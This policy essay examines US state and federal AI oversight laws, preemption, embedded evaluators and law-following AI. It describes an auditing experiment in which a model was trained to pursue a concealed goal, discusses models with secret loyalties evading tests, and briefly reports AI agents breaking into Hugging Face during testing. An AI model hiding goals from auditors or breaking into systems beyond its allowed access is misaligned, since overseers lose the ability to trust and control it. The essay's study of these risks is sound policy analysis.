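Jonathan Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide, sets out the main laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of compliance, starting in 2028. California also passed two acts in 2026 that should help create a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors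 with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

State politicians could also misuse oversight of AI developers. In November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let California order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Several frontier developers have their headquarters in the state, so a governor could use that power to do favours or settle grudges much as a president could, and it needs the same limits. This is a better objection to state regulation than the usual complaint that companies will have to satisfy many different regimes, because the state laws so far overlap heavily. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

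Obernolte and Trahan's first proposal, in June, was to override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act has no time limit and would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets.

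The case for a single federal rule is reasonable. Cyberattacks can cross state borders, and few states can hire people who understand frontier models. The bill would also replace the state audits with its own, and let state attorneys general receive the audit reports and sue developers for up to $1 million a day.

But if the federal attorney general sued a developer, the bill would bar states from starting cases over the same violations and require them to stop any already under way. States could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision. A president who wanted to protect a friendly developer could therefore have the Justice Department sue it and accept a weak settlement. The AT&T decree of 1956 shows that this risk is real.

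On 19 November Trahan's office published a revised summary that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Companies and their staff

A developer's terms of use can prohibit any customer, including the government, from using its models for certain purposes. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was meant to block a use that may be legal but that few voters ever approved. Such terms reduce the government's flexibility somewhat, and the objection that elected officials should make these choices is serious. The terms can also fail, because a developer can't enforce them if it can't see what a government customer is doing, and a competitor may accept the work.

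The D.C. Circuit's ruling made it riskier for developers to declare openly what their models will refuse to do, because it let the Pentagon treat such refusals as a supply-chain risk. Congress could amend the supply-chain statute to cover only deceptive or hidden interference. It could also put the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, where they would bind every supplier and agency. This would answer the objection that elected officials should set those limits rather than private companies.

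Outside evaluators who work inside a developer could notice if officials asked it to remove a model's safeguards for one agency. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require independent evaluators with "employee-like access" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). But secrets could leak, and evaluators are likely to come to see things as their hosts do, as some of the FAA's managers did with Boeing. Rotating them would help, but whom they report to matters even more. If they report only to the White House, they become a president's informants inside the companies, so they need a right to publish their findings or at least to take them to Congress and the courts.

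Protecting employees who object to unlawful orders makes it less likely that all of them will comply. In the earlier example, 50 people each had a 1% chance of refusing an unlawful order, and all of them would comply 60% of the time. If a law against retaliation raised each person's chance of refusing to 5%, all 50 would comply only 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), assuming they decide independently and one refusal is enough to stop the order. Connecticut already has whistleblower rules for frontier developers. Some employees will use such protection to leak trade secrets or pursue a quarrel with their managers. A law can reduce this by protecting reports to an inspector general or a congressional committee more strongly than reports to a newspaper. But government employees who suffer retaliation mostly have to complain to other parts of the executive branch.

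### Models that refuse unlawful orders

If AI does work that 50 officials used to do, laws that protect those officials no longer help prevent misuse. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose that developers train AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the user orders it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to a user and willing to commit crimes for him. They want the law to impose duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights, and think the case for law-following agents is especially strong in government.

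The law is often unclear. Two federal courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic punished the company for its speech, and a model asked to help carry out the exclusion could have found good arguments on both sides. A workable rule might copy the one for soldiers, who must disobey only plainly unlawful orders. But officials can make an order look lawful by obtaining a legal opinion. In 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved interrogation methods that many lawyers considered torture, and it withdrew its main opinion two years later. A model asked to assist with those interrogations would have helped if it deferred to the office, and would have been acting on its developer's view of the law if it overruled the office.

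The most serious objection to AI models that refuse orders is that they give power to whoever wrote their rules. A handful of employees could decide what every copy in the government will and won't do. This is true, but a model that obeys every order also gives power to the official who controls it. Choosing between a model that can refuse and one that always obeys is easier if the rules are public, Congress can change them, and they cover only clear crimes such as rigging an election. A company could not then use the rules to block policies it merely dislikes.

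Someone also has to check that the model has no hidden rules. A model with a secret loyalty could pass every test of whether it obeys the law and still follow one person's orders when it matters. Anthropic researchers tested this kind of audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

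The experiment suggests that auditors need deep access, but finding a planted goal in one experiment doesn't prove that they would find one hidden by a skilled plotter. Auditors also need to know which model the government is running on its classified networks. An auditor can compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one number is different, and a cleared inspector can later compare it with the hash of the copy in use. A match proves that the weights are the same, but it doesn't reveal what instructions officials have given the model.

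### What Congress can pass and what a president could ignore

Most limits on federal power need a federal law, but state audits, embedded evaluators, terms of use and AI models that follow the law do not. Congress could still require or protect them.

Democrats won both houses in November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supports a bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding President Trump's veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. National Law Review notes in *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* that the administration has opposed binding safety rules, and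 expects AI measures to need bipartisan support or a place in a bill that has to pass, such as the defence budget.

When the new Congress sits in January, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many of the plans that members and members-elect have already put forward, including a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined on 19 November, would combine "targeted emergency authority" with due process and leave states free to go further, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). As of early December, lawmakers hadn't agreed on whether to override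 state laws (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill's definition excludes incidents during structured testing, the setting in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, two departments would have overlapping powers, and a president could use whichever had the weaker safeguards unless Congress reconciled the two laws.

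Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress and kill switches might win supermajorities. These measures include more new duties for companies than limits on officials, and a president is most likely to veto the limits. Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his signature. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask about CAISI's independence and about political pressure on chip licences. Companies will usually answer a subpoena, but an administration may not, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials who refuse.

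Any safeguard that requires officials to act, such as by sending a notice or publishing their reasons, fails if they don't and nobody can make them. A safeguard is more robust if it lets someone outside the executive refuse or speak.

| Safeguard | Needs a new federal law? | If the executive ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and written reasons | Yes, to bind officials | A court can cancel the order if the developer sues |
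| Orders that lapse | Yes | The developer can restore the model and fight any penalty in court |
| Notice to Congress | Yes | Fails, unless the developer may tell Congress itself |
| State audits | No, if Congress leaves them alone | Continue, though the Justice Department can sue the state |
| Terms of use | No, but a law could protect them from retaliation | Fail if the developer can't see the misuse |
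| Embedded evaluators | No | Continue while the developer lets them in |
| Protection for staff | Partly, since states can protect company employees | Company employees can sue, but government employees may have nowhere to turn |
| Law-following models | No | Continue until officials get the model retrained or replaced |

Even the robust safeguards work only if developers are willing to use them. A company that expects to need an export licence next month may restore its model on day 15, or it may first ask the Commerce Department whether officials object.
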